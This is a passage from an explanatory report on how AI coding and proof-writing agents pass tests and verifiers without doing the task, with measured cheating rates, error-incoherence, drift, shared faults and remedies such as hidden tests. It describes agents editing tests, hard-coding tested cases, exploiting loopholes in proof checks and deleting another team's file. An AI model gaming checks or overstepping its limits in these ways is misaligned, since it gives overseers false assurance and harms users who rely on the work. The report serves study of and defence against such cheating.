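| 1% | 0.1% | 50% |
| 50% | 5% | 98% |

Ordinary testing is therefore safest on tasks that are easy for the AI. More capable models get more of today's tasks right, but people also give them harder ones.

### AI coders that satisfy the tests

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, measured how often AI agents pass tests without doing the task. They took programming problems from LiveCodeBench and repairs to real software from SWE-bench, then altered the tests to contradict the written instructions. They either changed one expected answer or added a test that contradicted an existing one. They told the agents to follow the instructions and leave the tests alone, and gave them up to ten attempts. No correct program could pass, so *r* was zero and every program that passed was wrong.

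GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one changed answer and 54% of those with contradictory tests, but only 2.9% of the LiveCodeBench problems with one changed answer. Some agents edited the tests, and others wrote code that detected a tested case and returned the answer needed to pass.

A practice test might wrongly require the deletion job to delete a certain six-year-old record. A careful agent would report the error. An agent that games tests might add an exception for that record's date, and the job would then delete real records from the same day. Shah and colleagues would probably call this misalignment, so their optimism about mistakes would not apply to it.

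Changing the instructions greatly reduced cheating on the simpler problems. GPT-5 cheated on 92% of the contradictory LiveCodeBench problems under a loose prompt, but on 1% when told to stop and explain any flawed test. A similar change helped much less on SWE-bench. Giving the models a formal way to hand the task to a person worked better there, cutting GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% and that of another OpenAI model, o3, from 49% to 12%, though it helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less. Many of the OpenAI models' cheats therefore seem to come from having no acceptable way to give up.

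These rates come from 2025 models on rigged tasks, so they don't show how often agents cheat in normal work. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI testing company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, comes closer by measuring how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that it was 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

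The lowest cheating rates are encouraging, but the test is small. Faisal reports that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times. If that means 125 runs per model, Astra cheated once, which is compatible with a true rate of almost 4%. Even at the observed 0.8%, an agent that does 1,000 tasks a day would cheat about eight times a day.

Gray Swan's definition of cheating also includes crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one run, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using. This could equally have been a careless mistake, like the database deletions, so cheating and honest error can be hard to tell apart.

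Rates on other tests have been much higher. The programming-tool company Cursor checked 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a harder version of SWE-bench, according to MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026). An AI auditor judged that in 63% of the successes, the model had looked up a known solution instead of working one out. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, audited 22 models on security exercises and found cheating in 37.1% of passes. Stricter instructions cut the overall rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but made four of the models cheat more.

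Users, by contrast, mostly complain about problems other than reward hacking. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 unverified public reports of misbehaving agents. An AI classifier labelled 43.4% as overeagerness and 17.2% as destructive actions, but only 6.0% as reward hacking and 1.2% as tampering with tests. The last two figures are probably too low, because users notice a missing file sooner than a program that passed its tests for the wrong reason.

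### Scattered errors and consistent ones

There is also evidence that capable models fail more like a tired worker than like an opponent. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same task many times, usually at least 30, and divided their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the error that stays the same across attempts, and variance is the error that changes between them. The researchers define "error-incoherence" as the share of total error that comes from variance.

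Suppose an agent writes the deletion job 30 times and 21 versions pass a test. If a pass scores 1 and a failure scores 0, the average score is 0.7. The squared bias is (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09, the variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and the total error is 0.30. Error-incoherence is therefore 0.21 / 0.30 = 70%. An agent that failed the test all 30 times would have an error-incoherence of zero.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, two small OpenAI models and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. The longer a model reasoned or acted, the more its errors varied. This held even among attempts at the same task, where longer attempts were about as accurate as shorter ones. The errors of larger Qwen3 models were more consistent on easy questions but tended to vary more on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was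 noisy.

Hägele and colleagues expect failures of advanced AI on complex tasks to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. That would suit ordinary engineering methods, because retrying or taking a vote often corrects errors that vary between attempts. When they averaged a model's answers, variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers, while bias did not change. Averaging is harder when an agent acts on the world, because an action such as deleting a database can't be repeated and averaged.

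However, error-incoherence measures the share of a model's error that comes from variance, not the size of the error. If bias shrinks faster than variance, the model becomes less coherent even though both are falling. A consistent error also does not imply a hidden aim. For example, an AI that always adds seven to the year errs consistently because it is wrong about leap days.

Errors that vary from one attempt to the next also stop being harmless when a search keeps whichever programs pass the tests. The search tries many programs with different errors, and the faulty ones it keeps are those whose errors the tests cannot detect.

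Hägele and colleagues' findings are compatible with those of Zhong and colleagues because the studies measured different situations. Hägele and colleagues think the goals in their tasks were well specified. They warn that where a training goal differs from what people want, that difference could cause most of the errors of very capable models, as other sources of error shrink. An altered test creates such a difference. The assumption that errors are honest and scattered is therefore most reasonable when the tests closely match what people want.

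### When use drifts away from the tests

A program that passed fair tests can become dangerous without changing, because its failure rate depends on which inputs occur in real use. Suppose the deletion job fails on one in 100,000 ordinary nights, but on one in 100 nights when the company is importing records from another firm. During testing, imports happen on one night in 1,000, and the overall failure rate is about one in 50,000. The company then starts buying rivals and imports records on one night in five. The job now fails about one night in 500, a hundred times as often as during testing.

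If no input becomes more than *k* times as common as it was in the tests, the failure rate cannot rise more than *k*-fold. In the example, nights with imports became 200 times as common. But this limit does not cover inputs that never occurred in the tests, such as records in a new format.

Drift is a particular problem when other AI agents supply the inputs, because they may adjust the inputs to get a result. Suppose a company tells an agent to reduce its storage costs, and the agent tries relabelling records until the deletion job removes more of them. The agent is searching the job for a gap, even though it isn't trying to destroy anything important. If one relabelling in 1,000 gets a recent record past the date check, a clerk who mislabels one record has a 0.1% chance of losing it, while an agent that tries 1,000 relabellings has a 63% chance of finding one that works.

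The company can compare each month's inputs with the ones it tested and run new tests when they differ. A proof would also cover the relabelled records, but it would protect them only if the specification used a date the agent could not change.

### One mistake in every copy

So far the number of failures has mattered more than their timing. Suppose 10,000 companies each ask the same AI model to write a deletion job, and each program has a 1% chance of containing the leap-year fault. The expected number of faulty programs is 100, whether or not the mistakes are independent. If they are independent, about 100 companies get a faulty program. If the model makes the same choice every time, there is a 99% chance that no company does and a 1% chance that all 10,000 do.

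Expected harm is higher when many failures happen together, because help is limited. If specialists can restore 200 databases a week, they can deal with 100 failures in a few days. With 10,000 failures, the last company waits almost a year, and some will have gone out of business by then. Multiplying the number of uses by the failure rate and an average loss leaves out this increase in the loss per failure.

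Dividing errors into bias and variance is useful here because copies of a model share only the bias. Switching suppliers may give less protection than it seems to, because different models can also share mistakes.

When a mistake is shared, whoever finds it first can warn everyone else, provided it appears at different companies on different days. A warning would come too late for a fault that appears everywhere on 29 February. Staged rollout does not help much either if each company's AI writes its own program, because there is no single release to hold back.

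### Do proofs fare better?

A proof also covers untested inputs, so a program that stores the answers to 30,000 practice nights cannot satisfy a theorem about every possible night. But an AI searching for a proof can still exploit whatever the specification leaves out, and the easiest program to prove correct may be useless, such as a deletion job that deletes nothing. The selection formula still applies, with *m* now being the share of wrong programs that meet the specification.

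Measurements suggest that AI often writes weak specifications. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, had Claude Opus 4.7 solve simple coding tasks with programs that the Dafny verifier could check. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of those accepted had no postcondition, which is a statement of what the result must be. Dafny had confirmed, for example, that these programs would finish running, but not that their answers were right. The likely cause was the prompt, whose example had no postcondition either.

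The same researchers built a system that requires every proof to refer to a separate specification. Even then, 11.5% of the fully verified programs failed hidden tests on one set of problems and 14.8% on another. Some of those failures may come from faults in translating the programs or in the tests.

*Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) studied 14,936 specifications that a verifier had accepted for short Java programs. AI models wrote nearly all of them. About 22.7% had no postcondition, and 5.6% came with code that the tool or model had changed. Only 35.6% both held on most valid runs and rejected most wrong outputs. One specification, for a program that swaps uppercase and lowercase letters, required a lowercase letter to become uppercase but didn't require it to be the same letter, so a program that turned every lowercase letter into Z would have met it.

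Most of these mistakes look like ordinary errors. *Re:Form* (2025) examined 115 failures of a model trained to write specifications and found that 60 of the specifications were too weak but only four were trivial. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) inspected a small sample of successful proofs and found that about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations of the original. It found no cheating beyond what its automatic checks had already caught.

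However, a model trained against a proof checker can learn to game the checks. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) describes a model trained by reinforcement learning to write Lean proofs. Around the 80th step of training, its success rate rose sharply because it had found loopholes in the checks around Lean. On 1,024 training problems, 97.6% of its proofs passed the existing checks but only 27.9% passed a stricter one, so about 71% of its apparent successes were false. After the researchers closed the loopholes and resumed training from step 80, 68.6% of the proofs passed the existing checks and 48.7% passed the stricter one, so the model produced more genuine proofs than before.

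The original checks confirmed that the theorem was the right one but let the model edit the definitions and commands around it. A proof gate also has to control those.

Specifications written by other people can also be unsound. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) checked about 10,000 published problems for testing proof-writing AI, including several versions of the same collections. They found 398 defects that a computer could confirm, such as false theorems and assumptions that nothing could satisfy. An AI cannot honestly prove a false theorem, but it can easily earn a reward by proving a theorem whose assumptions are impossible to satisfy.

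Proof has an advantage over tests when someone other than the AI writes a short and complete specification, as the company can for the deletion job. When the AI writes both the program and the specification, passing verification may provide very little assurance.

### Hidden tests, fresh properties and independent authors

The simplest remedy is to hide the tests. When Zhong and colleagues hid them, cheating fell almost to zero, but the agents also did worse on the normal tasks. The drop in cheating was partly inevitable, because an agent can hardly satisfy a false test that it cannot see. Vempaty and colleagues' results better show what extra tests can find. On one benchmark, 92.6% of their programs passed the basic tests and 77.4% passed a larger set, so about one in six of the programs that passed the basic tests was wrong.

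Hidden tests work well only if they differ from the visible ones. In the first example, 10 correct versions and about 10 wrong ones passed the visible tests. If the hidden tests catch 99% of those wrong versions, only about 1% of the remaining passes are wrong. If they share the visible tests' blind spots and miss half of the wrong versions, about five remain, and a third of the passes are wrong. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found in *EvilGenie* that an AI judge was very good at spotting clear cases of gaming and that hidden tests added little.

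The tests also don't stay hidden for long if the company reports each failure and lets the AI try again. After enough attempts, the AI is in effect searching for code that passes those particular tests. Property-based testing reduces this problem because the library can generate new inputs for every attempt, which makes stored answers useless.

New inputs from the same generator can still miss the same fault, so the properties and generators need to change too. For the deletion job, a tester could go through every date and check that records made one day apart expire within about a day of each other. The leap-year fault breaks this rule badly, so the tester can detect it without calculating a seven-year anniversary.

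It also helps if whoever writes the program does not decide what counts as correct. *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (2026) compared programs that a model, Kimi-K2.7-Code, wrote for its own specifications with programs it wrote for reliable specifications. The verifier accepted 91 in each case. But when success also required the specification to cover what the user had asked for, the success rate was 34 points lower with the model's own specifications.

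A second AI can write the specification with little effort, but it may share the first one's misunderstandings. Tests can catch some of these before anyone writes the program. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026) proposes testing each specification and rejecting any that fails. Such checks can be strict. When Vempaty and colleagues applied one to 1,316 programs that had valid proofs and had passed hidden tests, only 40.7% passed the check.

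The company should also keep a record of failed attempts. With the tests in the first example, an AI that is right 90% of the time usually passes on its first attempt, while one that is right 1% of the time needs about 50 attempts on average. So a program that passed on the fiftieth attempt deserves much less trust than one that passed on the first, but an engineer who sees only the finished program and its test results cannot tell the two apart.
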